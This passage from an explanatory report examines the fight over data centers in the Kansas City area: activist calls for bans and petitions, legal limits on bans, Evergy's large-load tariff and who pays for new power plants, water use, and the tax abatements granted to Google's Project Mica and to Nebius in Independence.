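By August 11 the activists had turned against the task force. Brooke Bowlin of Sunrise Movement KC told Flores she feared that elected leaders would use it as an excuse to delay "real data center protections." The activists also objected to the membership rules, which required experts in energy development and other fields that the activists found "too open to interpretation," according to a post quoted by Tony's Kansas City. They expected the mayor to appoint people who wouldn't represent voters and whom voters couldn't control.

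In a second post quoted by Tony's Kansas City, Sunrise credited "all the public and internal pressure" for sending the ordinance to legal review instead of a hearing, and immediately called for a full ban. The group may well be right about the cause, although ordinances also go to lawyers because of drafting problems.

The activists' complaint about delay was fair. Two years of study without a pause is a long time when Google says it can finish a data center in 18 to 24 months. But they also helped stop a public inquiry into utility rates, and three months later the mayor said the city needed more research. Willett could have addressed the complaint about delay by pairing the task force with a pause. It's less clear what he could have done about its membership, because people who know enough about power grids to advise a city have often worked for a utility or a developer.

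### From special permits to a ban

In January, activists were asking for much less. Sunrise Movement Kansas City's *Tell City Council to require special use permits for all data centers!* was a letter campaign aimed at the committee hearing two days before the zoning vote. The requirement would have made every data center go through its own city approval process, with public comment. The campaign argued that data centers pollute, prolong fossil fuel use, raise energy rates and get tax abatements that take money from schools.

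Most of the more than 100 residents who submitted online testimony on the zoning change also wanted stricter rules, according to KCUR (2026). They got part of what they asked for, including a requirement for public feedback on development plans.

By August, Sunrise and KC Data Center Watchdog had gone further, jointly calling for a total ban on new data centers in the city. The two groups overlap, since Watchdog draws on Sunrise as well as Missouri Workers Power and the renters' group KC Tenants.

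Bowlin argues that without a ban, developers will keep proposing data centers. Under a permit system, residents have to turn out against every application and win every time. A developer who loses can come back with a new plan or try another site. Atlanta partly addresses this by refusing to reconsider a rejected application for 24 months, according to the AI Now Institute, but that doesn't stop other developers from applying.

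Watchdog has also argued that Kansas City is "surrendering millions in tax revenue to corporations," as Higginbotham reported. This is a good argument against tax breaks but a poor one for a ban. The city would collect the full tax if it allowed a data center and refused the abatement, whereas a ban would leave it with no tax from the project.

The environmental reasons fit a ban better, because a data center uses the same amount of electricity whatever its tax bill. AI Now similarly argues that zoning data centers onto industrial land keeps them away from houses but doesn't reduce their demand for water and power. A city ban might not reduce that demand either, because Evergy serves customers across the metro, and a campus that moved from Kansas City to a suburb could draw on the same power plants.

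Peculiar, a small city south of Kansas City, banned data centers in 2024, before any had been built there. Boone, in *What Does Progress Look Like?*, treats that ban as the start of the region's organized opposition. Groton, Connecticut, began with a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500. The building trades therefore have some reason to suspect that a pause can lead to a ban. Some opponents hope it will. In Independence, they welcomed the city's 180-day pause but wished it went further, according to Palmer (2026), in *‘A good start’*.

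Groton's ban still allows small data centers. The Kansas City activists asked for "a ban on data centers, full stop," which taken literally would also block new ones as small as the one in the Kansas City Star's former printing plant, which few people seem upset about. A size limit would make the proposal easier to defend and would match Lucas's pause, which covers only large projects.

On November 15, about 50 people met at Westport Presbyterian Church to discuss how to get a ban, either from the council or by a public vote. The blogger behind Tony's Kansas City was unimpressed by the turnout and attributed the effort to about two dozen young activists. A meeting of that size isn't much evidence of what a city of half a million wants, but 50 people may be enough to start a petition. The Star columnist David Hudnall wrote that city officials were "weighing their options," in a passage the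 blog quoted. Later that week, Lucas asked for a pause in a statement in Axios.

### How a public vote would work

Kansas City's charter lets residents propose ordinances. A committee of petitioners writes the text and collects signatures from registered voters equal to 5% of the votes cast for mayor at the last regular city election, which is a small number because turnout is low. If the petition qualifies and the council declines to adopt the ordinance, the committee can take the question to the ballot.

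Residents have used this route to overrule the council before. In 2019 the council renamed a boulevard, The Paseo, after Martin Luther King Jr. Opponents needed only 1,708 signatures to force a vote, and that November about 70% of voters restored the old name.

A petition to ban data centers would be legally riskier than one about a street name. Missouri law requires a city to publish notice and hold a public hearing before changing its zoning. A landowner could argue that a ban is a zoning change and that petitioners can't skip the hearing. Activists could try to write the ban as some other kind of regulation, but a judge might still treat it as zoning.

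Signatures don't guarantee a vote either. In Independence, opponents of the Nebius tax breaks collected about 5,000 signatures, but a Jackson County judge stopped their petition, according to Government Technology. They were trying to overturn a decision their council had already made, whereas Watchdog would be proposing a new law, so the ruling doesn't settle what would happen in Kansas City.

Residents in Kansas have been trying a similar method under a state statute, K.S.A. 12-3013. If enough people sign a petition, the city must either adopt the proposed ordinance as written or call an election, Wichita attorney Quinn Hughes told O'Shea Becker of KSHB. The threshold is much higher than in Kansas City, Missouri. Petitioners need signatures equal to 25% of the voters at the last city election in the largest class of cities, and 40% in smaller ones.

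The main legal dispute in Kansas is over whether a proposed ban is "legislative" or "administrative." Voters can use a petition to make new policy, but not to manage how a city carries out an existing one. Hughes said most ordinances contain some of each, so a court asks whether the proposal mainly pursues its own goals or changes how another policy works.

Courts and cities have treated similar petitions very differently. In Emporia, a court ordered the city to put a proposed ban on "high-impact data centers" on the November ballot. El Dorado's commissioners asked for a judicial review of a petition that used the same phrase, and put it on the ballot too after a judge ruled that it was legislative. In Ottawa, a lawyer retained by the city advised that the residents' petition was mostly administrative because it would block the city from applying its existing zoning code, and the commissioners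 took no action. The petitioners wrote back asking how their ordinance differed from El Dorado's and gave the city a deadline. When the deadline passed without a reply, they said they were looking for legal help.

Emporia's ordinance was also under legal review, so even a win at the polls might not have been final. Activists in Kansas City will probably face something similar. A petition is easy to start there, but the lawsuit afterward could take longer than the campaign.

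Some residents want a vote rather than a ban. In Blue Springs, east of Kansas City, one resident has pushed for a public vote on future data center proposals, according to Bradshaw. Voters could then accept a project they liked, which a ban would rule out. But they would also have to go through a campaign for each project, a burden Bowlin wants to end.

### Legal objections to a ban

AI Now supports local bans but concedes that existing law does not allow every local government to impose one. Kansas City is better placed than most because it has a home-rule charter. Under the Missouri constitution, a charter city can generally do whatever state law and its own charter don't forbid. The bigger danger is that the legislature could later forbid a ban, and Kehoe's enthusiasm for data centers suggests he might sign such a bill.

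Landowners could object that a ban takes away the value of their property. The Kansas Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts setbacks, noise standards and local review but warns against turning zoning into "a backdoor ban on the infrastructure behind modern commerce." This is a reasonable policy concern, but a legal claim for compensation looks weak because an owner who can't build a data center can usually still build a warehouse.

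A pause is even safer. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle owners to compensation. Independence and Jackson County chose pauses less than a fifth as long.

Technology companies and developers have also argued that rules aimed only at data centers are discriminatory. Courts usually uphold economic regulations that have some rational basis, and heavy demand for power would probably qualify. AI Now suggests avoiding the argument by regulating "large-load customers" or "high-impact facilities" of any kind. But a rule that also covers factories gives their owners a reason to oppose it. Data centers could also escape such a rule by becoming more efficient or moving some of their resource use elsewhere.

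None of these objections seems to rule out a carefully written ban on large new projects. A ban would be much harder to defend if it covered every server room or applied to campuses that already have approvals.

### Whether a study could change the outcome

Pausing for research makes sense only if the findings could support or weigh against new data centers. Lucas, Smith and Abarca all talk as though they could. If the city manager's evaluation found that new campuses would use little water, cover their own grid costs and bring in more tax than they cost, Lucas would have little reason to keep a pause in place. He did not commit to any such test in the remarks Axios published.

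Whether Watchdog and Sunrise could be satisfied depends on which of their reasons matters most. Evidence could resolve the complaints about bills and lost tax revenue, and a clean enough power supply might resolve the one about fossil fuels. Neither would resolve objections to the technology itself or to its uses. Hudnall described the people at the November meeting as uneasy about the technology as well as its footprint. AI Now worries about what the computers are used for, and gives the example of Palantir, a surveillance-technology company that uses Amazon's cloud and has contracts with US immigration enforcement.

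For officials too, a pause is a real inquiry only if it can end in a ban, as it did in Groton. Willett's task force would have spent two years on workforce development, community benefits and revenue, an agenda based on the assumption that the city will have more data centers. The activists who opposed the task force had already made up their minds, but they had some reason to think city officials had too.

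## Who pays for the power

Opponents of data centers in the Kansas City area expect households to pay for them through higher electric bills. Evergy and regulators in Kansas and Missouri say they have prevented this with a large-load tariff, a set of rates and contract terms for customers with very large power demand. It is too early to tell who is right, because most of the big campuses have barely begun to draw power.

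A new customer can raise or lower other customers' bills. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, since it has to pay for plants, lines and substations however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has $100 of fixed costs and sells 100 units, or $1 per unit. A data center then buys another 20 units. If serving it takes $15 of new equipment, the fixed cost per unit falls to about 96 cents and other customers pay less. If it takes $30, the fixed cost per unit rises to about $1.08 and they pay more, unless the utility charges the data center for the difference.

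In its *Report and Order* (2025) approving the tariff, the Missouri Public Service Commission found, citing one witness's written testimony, that data centers' steady consumption spreads fixed costs over more electricity and lowers the average cost for all customers. This holds as long as Evergy can serve the new data centers mostly with equipment it already has, but Evergy is planning to build a lot of new plants.

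### How much power Evergy has agreed to supply

By August 2026 Evergy had signed contracts for about 3 gigawatts of new large loads. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that 2.5 gigawatts of that was for data centers under the tariff, and the other 500 megawatts was for smaller large-load customers outside it. Evergy's large customers other than data centers include Panasonic's battery factory.

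Evergy's current peak load, the most power its customers use at any one time, is about 11 gigawatts, according to the investor site SentiSense's *Evergy Posts Strong Q1 Earnings, Lands New Customer and Reaffirms 2026 Guidance*.

| Stage in August 2026 | Size | Compared with present peak |
|---|---|---|
| Signed: data centers under the tariff | 2.5 GW | 23% |
| Signed: smaller large loads | 0.5 GW | 5% |
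| Advanced talks | 1 to 2 GW | 9% to 18% |
| Earlier-stage projects | Well over 10 GW | More than 90% |

These customers are spread across Evergy's territory in Kansas and Missouri, and they will take years to reach full demand. Even so, Evergy now expects its sales to grow by 7% to 8% a year through 2030. The past rate was 0.5% to 1% a year, according to the company's *EVRG Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. At 7%, sales would rise by nearly a third in four years.

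Digital Realty, which wants to build in De Soto, holds the most recent data center contract in the August total. The contract raised the signed total from 1.9 to 2.5 gigawatts, so it must be for roughly 600 megawatts. Evergy announced it in May without naming the customer. In November, De Soto's council was still postponing its vote on Digital Realty's development agreement. If the contract is for De Soto, as seems likely, the company committed to the power well before it knew whether it would get its tax incentives.

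The 3-gigawatt total may already be out of date. David Campbell, Evergy's chief executive, said in August that he was "highly confident" of signing at least one more large customer in 2026. On November 5, Evergy (2026) raised its profit forecast for the year from between $4.14 and $4.34 a share to between $4.35 and $4.50.

The more than 200 applications that Caisley mentioned to Higginbotham would add up to 15 gigawatts if each were for just 75 megawatts. That is more than all of Evergy's customers use at peak today. Most of these projects will probably never be built. A developer can ask several utilities about a single project and go with whichever offers power soonest. It can also apply before it has land, zoning or a tenant, any of which may fall through.

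In 2025 the Missouri commission's staff asked for quarterly lists of prospective customers from every regulated utility, partly to check whether several utilities were counting the same customer. The commissioners refused because the lists were commercially sensitive. Evergy will instead report once a year, without names, on the customers that have enrolled, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 200 applications are duplicates.

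Campbell's figure of 1 to 2 gigawatts for customers in advanced talks is a better guide to what might come next. These customers have acquired land or land rights and signed letters of agreement, but even they would mostly need the power after 2030.

### How the large-load tariff works

Kansas regulators approved their version of the tariff on November 6, 2025, and Missouri regulators approved theirs a week later. The Missouri rates took effect on March 9, 2026, under the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Tariffs* (2026). The main terms are the same in both states.

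The tariff covers new facilities with an expected peak demand of 75 megawatts or more, and existing customers that expand by that much. Missouri's legislature had required special terms only above 100 megawatts, so the regulators went further than the law required.

A customer forecasts its peak demand for each year, and the forecast becomes its contract capacity, the amount of power it reserves. The customer then commits to at least 12 years of service, which can follow a ramp-up period of up to five years while it fills its buildings with servers. The Kansas Corporation Commission expects most customers to use the full ramp-up, for a total of 17 years (*KCC approves large load rate plan with consumer protections*, 2025).

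The customer pays a minimum bill every month, whether or not it uses the power. The largest parts of the bill are likely to be the demand charges, which pay for keeping plants and lines ready. Evergy calculates these charges on at least 80% of the contract capacity. The minimum also includes a "cost stabilization rider," an extra charge that Evergy recalculates every year to recover any cost of serving these customers that its other rates don't cover. A customer with an economic development discount on its electricity still pays the rider.

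The customer first puts up collateral worth two years of minimum bills. It also pays for the substations and line extensions that connect its site to the grid.

The contract renews for five years at a time unless the customer gives 36 months' notice. A customer that leaves early owes an exit fee equal to its minimum bills for the rest of the contract, or for 12 months if that is more.

### A 200-megawatt example

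Suppose a data center reserves 200 megawatts but uses only 100. It pays demand charges on 160 megawatts, because the minimum is 80% of what it reserved. If it used 190 megawatts, it would pay for 190.

The 80% rule doesn't apply to the electricity itself, which Evergy bills separately for each kilowatt-hour used. At the rate Evergy requested for its Missouri Metro utility, just under 3 cents, using 100 megawatts around the clock for a 30-day month would cost about $2.15 million. Charging only for use is reasonable because Evergy doesn't have to generate or buy the electricity a data center leaves unused.

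A company that leaves after year 5 of a 12-year contract with no ramp-up period owes minimum bills for the remaining 84 months. If it didn't give three years' notice, by the end of year 2, the Missouri Public Service Commission adds two more minimum bills for each missing month of notice.

| Notice given | Minimum bills owed |
|---|---|
| 36 months | 84 |
| 12 months | 132 |
| None | 156 |

(The commission's press release describes the penalty as two minimum bills for every month left in the contract, which would bring the total to 252. The order itself is the better authority.)

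These terms are harsh for a solvent company. If the company has run out of money, however, Evergy might be able to collect only the collateral. In the example, the collateral covers 24 of the 84 months, and Evergy would have to seek payment for the other 60 alongside the company's other creditors.

Customers with strong credit and enough cash can skip 25% to 60% of the collateral, so Evergy might hold the equivalent of less than ten months of a large technology company's bills. This seems sensible, since a company like Google is very unlikely to default. The bigger risk is a developer without a tenant, which would probably have to post the full two years of bills. If it never found a tenant, that collateral could fall well short of what Evergy had spent.

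### Who signed and who didn't

Kansas regulators approved a unanimous settlement. Its negotiators included Evergy, Google, environmental groups, several school districts, the commission's staff and the Citizens' Utility Ratepayer Board, which represents households and small businesses. Caisley called the Kansas design "a model" for other states, according to the Lawrence Times' *New Kansas rules set guidelines for data centers, big power users*. The Sierra Club also signed, though it still has concerns. Its lawyer, Sarah Rubenstein, said that without the tariff, families and small businesses could end up paying for data centers.

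Missouri's settlement had much less support from the consumer side. Google, the Sierra Club and an industry group called the Data Center Coalition signed it. The Office of the Public Counsel, which represents utility customers, did not sign, and neither did the commission's staff, who formally objected and proposed a different tariff.

The staff wanted to track the cost of each large customer much more closely, with 25 separate elements in the price. They also wanted to charge exit fees automatically whenever a customer's demand stayed below half of its contracted level for three months. The commissioners rejected the plan as too complicated and said it could drive companies to other states. They had a point about the exit fees, because three months of low demand doesn't mean a data center is closing. The risk of losing business is a separate objection, because a tariff can put off developers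 and still protect households very well.

The commissioners were trying to attract industry while protecting other customers. They approved the tariff under Senate Bill 4, a 2025 Missouri law meant partly to attract industry. The law requires large customers to pay their "representative share" of costs and forbids passing "unjust or unreasonable" costs on to everyone else. Data centers could therefore legally raise household bills somewhat, if regulators considered the increase reasonable.

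The staff also wanted to cap large customers at 33% of the load of each of Evergy's Missouri utilities. The commissioners said, correctly, that the staff had given no analysis to justify that number, and they set no limit. The lack of a limit matters because a regulated utility in Missouri has to serve nearly anyone in its territory who asks. Once a city approves a company's data center, Evergy can take time to study the connection and can make the company pay for it, but it can't easily refuse.

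The public counsel also asked for a community benefits program to help poor households with energy bills and home insulation. In its 2025 testimony, Evergy objected that no other state had such a program, though it now wants communities to ask developers for benefits. The commissioners rejected the program, saying they had seen no authority for making one class of customers fund programs for another.

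### Costs that could still reach other customers

Fuel costs are the clearest gap. Evergy's Missouri utilities have a fuel adjustment clause, which passes changes in the cost of fuel and purchased power on to customers between full rate reviews. If the extra energy Evergy buys for a new data center costs more than the data center pays for it, the clause spreads most of the shortfall across all customers.

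Suppose the data center in the 100-megawatt case pays 3 cents per kilowatt-hour but the energy costs Evergy 4 cents. The gap is $720,000 a month. If the energy cost 2 cents, other customers would gain the same amount. The public counsel asked for separate clauses for large loads and for everyone else. The commissioners replied that they could change the clause only in a general rate case, so they left it unchanged for now.

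A decision in Evergy Missouri Metro's pending rate case is due by January 6, 2027, according to the investor site InTickers' *Evergy, Inc. (EVRG) Stock Analysis*.

A second gap is that a data center pays for the equipment that connects it to the grid, but doesn't directly pay for upgrades to the wider transmission network. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the regional grid for a group of utilities, directs those upgrades under federal rules. The Kansas Corporation Commission says the costs must be shared in a way that is "at least roughly commensurate" with the benefits. Households could reasonably pay part of the cost of a line that makes the whole grid more reliable. But if the line was needed mainly because of one data center campus, they could end up paying for something they wouldn't otherwise have needed.

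Shared power plants raise a similar problem because Evergy doesn't assign a gas plant to a particular customer. Regulators usually divide the cost of all the plants among classes of customers based on how much each class uses at peak times. Data centers then pay part of the cost of both the old, partly paid-off plants and the expensive new ones, and everyone else helps pay for the new ones too. The cost stabilization rider is supposed to correct for this, but whether it does depends largely on how Evergy calculates it each year and how closely regulators check the calculation.

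Evergy's rates stay fixed between rate cases, so if a data center starts paying in the meantime, the extra revenue can go to shareholders for a while. According to CEO Interviews, a site that compiles executives' statements, Campbell has said that large customers will pay higher rates than existing customers and that the revenue will "directly mitigate future rate increases" for others. That can happen only once regulators count the new revenue when they set rates.

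The Missouri commission's staff wanted Evergy to set this revenue aside for customers from the start. The commissioners called the idea premature because Evergy had no customers on the tariff yet. They also thought it was one-sided because Evergy would have had to absorb any extra costs. Evergy's 2025 rate settlement in Kansas included a mechanism for sharing earnings, and the Missouri commissioners noted that they could adopt something similar later.

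Some customers avoid the tariff. A 70-megawatt data center, for example, falls below the threshold. The Lawrence Times reported that in Kansas, a company that receives certain state incentives may be able to negotiate a special contract instead. Meta's campus in the Northland opened in August 2025, months before the Missouri rates took effect, so it must have started on other terms.

The last gap is that contracts can end long before a gas plant is paid off. A plant can run for 35 years or more, but a large customer can leave after 12, or 17 with the ramp-up. It would apparently owe no exit fee if it gave proper notice and stayed through its term. If Evergy spread the cost of a plant evenly over 35 years, about half would still be unpaid after 17. Evergy might find another buyer for the power or use the plant to replace an older one. Otherwise, the remaining customers would have to cover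 the unpaid cost.

### New plants and Missouri's construction charge

Evergy plans to build more than 5 gigawatts of generation through 2032, Utility Dive reported in August. About 3.9 gigawatts would be natural gas, with close to 800 megawatts of solar and 450 megawatts of batteries. Evergy's current capacity is 15.8 gigawatts, so the additions would increase it by about a third if the company closed no plants.

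A utility needs more capacity than its peak demand because some plants may break down and it can't count on the full output of its wind and solar farms on a hot, still evening. The current fleet may therefore have less to spare above an 11-gigawatt peak than it appears to.

Two of the new gas plants are going up in Kansas, one in the Hutchinson area and one in Sumner County. Each will supply 705 megawatts, and together they will cost more than $2 billion, according to the Office of the Kansas Governor's *Governor Kelly Announces Evergy to Invest More than $2B*. At that price, 3.9 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $5.5 billion.

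Data centers are clearly a large part of the reason Evergy needs new plants, though it would need some anyway as old ones wear out and other customers use more power. Campbell said in August that any load beyond the 3 gigawatts already signed would require still more generation. A regulated utility also earns a return on what it invests, so Evergy has a financial interest in building that its customers don't entirely share.

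Missouri households may start paying for new power plants before the plants produce any electricity. Traditionally, a utility had to finish a plant before it could charge customers for it. A state law signed in 2025 lets utilities charge for projects still under construction, the St. Louis American reported. For example, if Evergy had spent $500 million on an unfinished plant and regulators allowed it a 7% return, customers would owe $35 million a year during construction.

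When customers pay the financing costs as they arise, the finished plant costs less because those costs don't accumulate interest. But households would start paying right away for a plant meant partly for data centers that may not arrive until years later. Someone who moved away before the plant opened would get nothing for the money. If a data center canceled, its exit fee would go to Evergy, with no guarantee that regulators would return it to the people who had paid early.

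When the commissioners approved the tariff in November 2025, Evergy was not yet collecting any such charges from existing customers, so the commissioners declined to decide how data center revenue might offset the charges.

The same law covers Ameren, the main electric utility in St. Louis. Ameren officials have said that data centers won't directly raise residents' rates. But James O'Mara, Ameren's manager of economic development, told a city committee that all customers would help pay to expand the grid for large loads. O'Mara wasn't describing Evergy's tariff, which is separate, but his remark shows how a utility can truthfully say that data centers won't "directly" raise rates while expecting households to pay for some of the grid expansion those centers need.

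### Household bills so far

The clearest recent increase on the Kansas side came in October 2025, when regulators let Evergy raise its rates by $128 million a year. It had asked for $196.4 million. According to the Hutch Post's *KCC approves $128M rate increase for Evergy* (2025), this added about $8.47 to the monthly bill of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours, or a little over $100 a year.

The increase applied to Evergy Kansas Central, one of several Evergy utilities with their own rates, but not to Evergy Kansas Metro, which serves part of the Kansas City area.

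Data centers probably did not cause the extra $8.47 in Kansas, or at least none of the explanations for the increase mentioned them. The Kansas Corporation Commission's *KCC approves unanimous settlement agreement in Evergy rate case* (2025) attributed the increase to replacing aging equipment and making the grid more reliable. The Citizens' Utility Ratepayer Board's *CURB News* (2025) listed Evergy's own reasons, which included new infrastructure and changes in the cost of capital.

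But this doesn't tell us much about whether the tariff works, because Kansas regulators settled the rate case six weeks before they approved the tariff, and the new gas plants weren't running. If data centers raise household bills, the increase will show up in later rate cases, once Evergy asks to recover the cost of the new plants. The same newsletter reported that Kansas regulators had approved two gas plants and a solar facility for Evergy Kansas Central, so Evergy will make those requests.

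The pending case in Missouri could give an early indication of how the commissioners treat revenue from large customers and whether they are willing to separate the fuel costs. It won't settle who pays for the power, since most of the signed demand will arrive later in the decade.

### Nebius and the city-owned utility in Independence

Independence Power & Light, the city's own utility, is the likely supplier for the Nebius campus, although a customer this large might also buy power elsewhere.

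If Nebius buys power from the city of Independence, Evergy's tariff won't apply. Missouri's law on large customers covers investor-owned utilities such as Evergy and Ameren, not city-owned ones. Nebius would face a 12-year commitment, an 80% minimum, collateral requirements and exit fees only if Independence had put such terms in its rates or in its contract with Nebius. If Nebius bought from Evergy instead, the tariff would apply to any new load above 75 megawatts.

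Independence could negotiate terms at least as strict as Evergy's, and it has more reason to, because a small utility has fewer customers to share a loss. If Evergy lost $10 million on a large customer and could spread the loss across all of its 1.7 million accounts, each would pay about $6. In Independence, a city of about 120,000 people, the same loss would be more than $80 per resident.

Kansas City, Kansas, is in a similar position with its Board of Public Utilities. The protections in the Evergy tariff cover only Evergy's customers, so claims that regulators have protected residents may not apply to people in either city.

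### Water

Water use is a smaller issue than power for the newest local projects, if their developers' figures are right. Digital Realty forecasts that its first two buildings in De Soto will use 25,000 gallons a day, about as much as 80 typical American homes at 300 gallons each.

Generating the electricity also takes water, because many gas plants evaporate it for cooling. A data center that saves water by running more electric chillers moves some of its water use to the power plant.

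Missouri's public counsel asked the state Public Service Commission to make every large customer study its energy efficiency, its effect on power quality, and its water use relative to its computing. The commission refused, finding that large customers already manage water and energy themselves and that the studies would duplicate their work. Its evidence included a statement by Meta, submitted in Evergy's testimony, that the Kansas City campus uses "significantly more water efficient" cooling than the industry standard. That may well be true, but Meta didn't give a percentage or a number of gallons, which would have been easier to check.

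## What the tax breaks cost and what they return

A tax break on a data center costs a community money only if the company would have built there without it. If Google would otherwise have gone to another state, Kansas City loses nothing by waiving 75% of the tax and gains the other 25%. If Google would have come anyway, the schools and the city lose the 75%. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tax break, so both sides tend to argue from headline numbers, some of which mean much less than they seem to.

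### How incentive bonds work

Port KC's *Board of Commissioners Meeting Minutes* (2026) call the kind of deal behind Google's $10 billion in bonds a "bond-financed sale-leaseback." The developer pays for its own project by buying the agency's bond, so the $10 billion is neither a gift to Google nor a debt of the city.

Suppose a developer wants to put up a $100 million building. Port KC issues a $100 million bond and the developer buys it. Port KC puts the money into the building, takes title to it and leases it back to the developer. The developer's rent covers the principal and interest on the bond, and Port KC pays that money back to the developer as the bond's owner.

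This circular arrangement is meant to give Port KC title to the property. Government agencies don't pay property tax, so none is due on the building while Port KC owns it. The developer instead makes whatever payment in lieu of taxes it has negotiated. When the exemption ends, Port KC hands responsibility for the land back to the developer, and normal taxes begin.

Cities can do the same thing under a state law, Chapter 100, which Independence used for Nebius. According to the City of Independence's *Nebius Data Center FAQs*, the company usually buys the bonds itself, so it would be the main creditor on them if it went bankrupt. Brandon Smith, Liberty's development director, said his city would not back the bonds for Metrobloks but that some other cities do back theirs, KCUR reported.

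The bond amount is also a poor guide to the size of the tax break. For Google's first Kansas City campus, Port KC approved up to $25 billion in bonds over 35 years, although the announced investment was $1 billion. The limit is probably that high to cover decades of replacement servers. The Ingram's article *KC Council sets stage for $8.2 billion in Golden Plains Tech Park* described a plan with up to $103.8 billion in bonds and $8.2 billion in incentives, or about 8 cents of tax break for each dollar of bonds.

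Jon Stephens of Port KC has called such bonds "effectively a contractual promise that the company will spend those private dollars," according to KSHB's *'We need jobs, not promises'*. That slightly overstates the commitment, because the authorization is for "up to" $10 billion and the company can spend less.

Port KC can attach conditions to these deals. A state appeals court ruled in 1981 that sale-leasebacks of this type don't trigger Missouri's prevailing wage law, because the developer's side employs the workers, not the public body. In March 2026, eight months after the Google vote, Port KC's staff recommended requiring prevailing wages by contract on data centers costing more than $3 million. The developer would pay the extra cost.

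### Google's Project Mica

Besides the 75% property tax break, Keegan lists full exemptions from state and local sales taxes on construction materials and equipment.

It's hard to say what the schools will receive. Port KC's *Board of Commissioners Meeting Minutes* (2025) list the bond authorization for Mica on July 28 but none of its terms. Stephens told KSHB before the vote that the deal would still mean "millions of new dollars for our schools." Asked whether schools were already getting such money from data centers, he replied that Kansas City's data centers were "still pretty new."

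A rough calculation suggests that "millions" is about right for the buildings. Missouri assesses commercial buildings at 32% of market value, so $1 billion of construction would add $320 million to the tax base if the assessor valued it at cost. The Smithville School District's levy is about $4.84 per $100 of assessed value, according to a table from the City of Kansas City, Missouri. If the whole campus lies in that district, the buildings would bring its schools about $15.5 million a year at the full rate, or $3.9 million with the abatement. The city's levy would bring in another $5.4 million at the full rate, or about $1.4 million with the abatement.

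The bigger uncertainty is whether the abatement covers equipment, which accounts for most of the $10 billion. Missouri taxes business equipment as personal property, assessed at a third of its value. For each $1 billion of servers, Google would owe the Smithville schools about $16 million a year while the servers are new, or $4 million if the 75% abatement applied. Data Center Dynamics' *Officials grant data center project in Kansas City tax breaks* reported that the abatement covers "real property taxes," meaning land and buildings, while Keegan and Higginbotham wrote of property taxes in general. If it covers only land and buildings, Google might pay full tax on its servers or have a separate agreement about them. The Golden Plains plan waived all property tax on each phase's equipment purchases for five years.

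Of the bonds, $9 billion are for internal systems and upgrades, so Port KC probably intends to take title to the equipment. The terms for that equipment could matter more to the schools than the 75% on the buildings, and Port KC should be able to state them briefly.

Google's upfront payment of $1.75 million is small next to these amounts, but it doesn't depend on construction progress, as Axios reported, so the schools keep it even if Google stops after one building. KSHB's *Port KC commissioners approve $10 billion in taxable revenue bonds* says the $1.5 million for Smithville will go to the high school's workforce program. That $1.5 million equals about five weeks of the full school tax on $1 billion of buildings.

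Bill Drummond, a resident, told KSHB before the vote that he would be "Google's best friend" if the company signed a community benefit agreement that helped the whole city. He didn't want "a token amount of money given over to the school district." Port KC said it had made such an agreement a priority for Mica.

School districts have little formal control over these deals. Kansas City Public Schools complains in *Tax Incentives* that boards appointed by the mayor, including Port KC's, can grant abatements of up to 25 years even when schools and libraries object. The district's objections can still matter. In December 2025, Port KC put off a vote on another development deal after Superintendent Jennifer Collier called it "a betrayal," KCUR reported.

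### Nebius in Independence

The Independence council approved tax breaks for Nebius by 5-2 on March 2, 2026. The deal waives about 90% of the property tax for 20 years on up to $150.6 billion of buildings and equipment. According to KCUR's *Independence to vote on $6 billion tax break* (2026), the city's cost-benefit analysis projected that Nebius would pay $651.5 million over that time. Without the abatement, it would owe $6.9 billion on the same campus, and the difference is the $6.26 billion tax break reported in headlines.

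The payments go to these bodies:

| Taxing body | Projected 20-year payments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Independence School District | $463.4 million | 71.1% |
| Fort Osage School District | $62.7 million | 9.6% |
| Jackson County | $54.7 million | 8.4% |
| Mid-Continent Public Library | $30.7 million | 4.7% |
| Metropolitan Community College | $17.4 million | 2.7% |
| Mental health and disability services | $16.7 million | 2.6% |
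| State of Missouri | $3.0 million | 0.5% |
| City of Independence | $2.8 million | 0.4% |

The two school districts get about 81% of the money and the city gets less than half a percent, so the council was mostly waiving taxes that would have gone to other bodies. The city gains through its utilities, which pass 9.8% of their revenue to the general fund. Lisa Reynolds, the interim city manager, estimated that these transfers could bring in $30 million a year once the campus was complete. That is nearly as much as all the taxing bodies combined would get from Nebius in an average year.

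This gives the city a strong reason to want the campus at almost any level of property tax. But David Martin, an attorney advising the city, told the council that no other taxing body had objected, and the Independence School District's board passed a resolution in favor of the project.

Martin's main argument was that the land now brings in about $2,200 a year in property tax, while Nebius would pay about $32 million a year once the project is fully built. Council member Bridget McCandless, who voted yes, said the company had answered all her questions and the agreement protected the city, according to KCUR's *Independence gives billions in tax breaks for a massive data center* (2026).

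Some of the protections are strong. If construction stops for 90 consecutive days, or the data center stops operating for 180 days, the payments rise to 100% of the normal tax. Martin pointed out that the city could also threaten to withdraw the abatement if Nebius broke other terms, and by then the company would already have spent its money on the site.

The investment requirement is weaker. Nebius must spend at least $11.9 billion on equipment by September 2030, or its payments go up in proportion to the shortfall. It plans to spend roughly $36 billion by the end of that year, so it could miss its plan by two-thirds without a penalty. In that case, the schools would receive far less than projected.

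The projections also depend almost entirely on servers. About $640 million of the $651.5 million would come from equipment, assuming Nebius spends $144 billion over the period and replaces its chips every five years. The buildings, which would cost $6.6 billion, would bring in only $11.5 million, with Nebius paying 14 cents per square foot for the first 12 years. If $640 million is 10% of the full tax on equipment, the full tax on the buildings would be about $500 million. The abatement on the buildings would then be about 98%, so the "90% abatement" figure is accurate only for the equipment.

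Residents asked why Nebius should get a 90% tax abatement when Google got 75%. Andy Collins told the council that 75% would be "more appropriate." Martin replied that Nebius would pay about 3.5% more in taxes and payments than it would under a plan like Google's, because Google's abatement lasts five years longer.

Nebius's terms can bring in more tax than Google's over 25 years, despite the larger annual discount, because the discount ends five years sooner. Suppose a campus would owe $100 in tax every year. Under Google's terms it pays $25 a year for 25 years, or $625. Under Nebius's terms it pays $10 a year for 20 years and then the full $100 for five, or $700. However, in the first 20 years Google's terms bring in $500 and Nebius's only $200, so a school district that needs teachers in 2030 would reasonably prefer Google's. Nebius's terms bring in more only if the company is still there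 in the 2040s with plenty of valuable equipment, and the council at that time refuses to give it another abatement.

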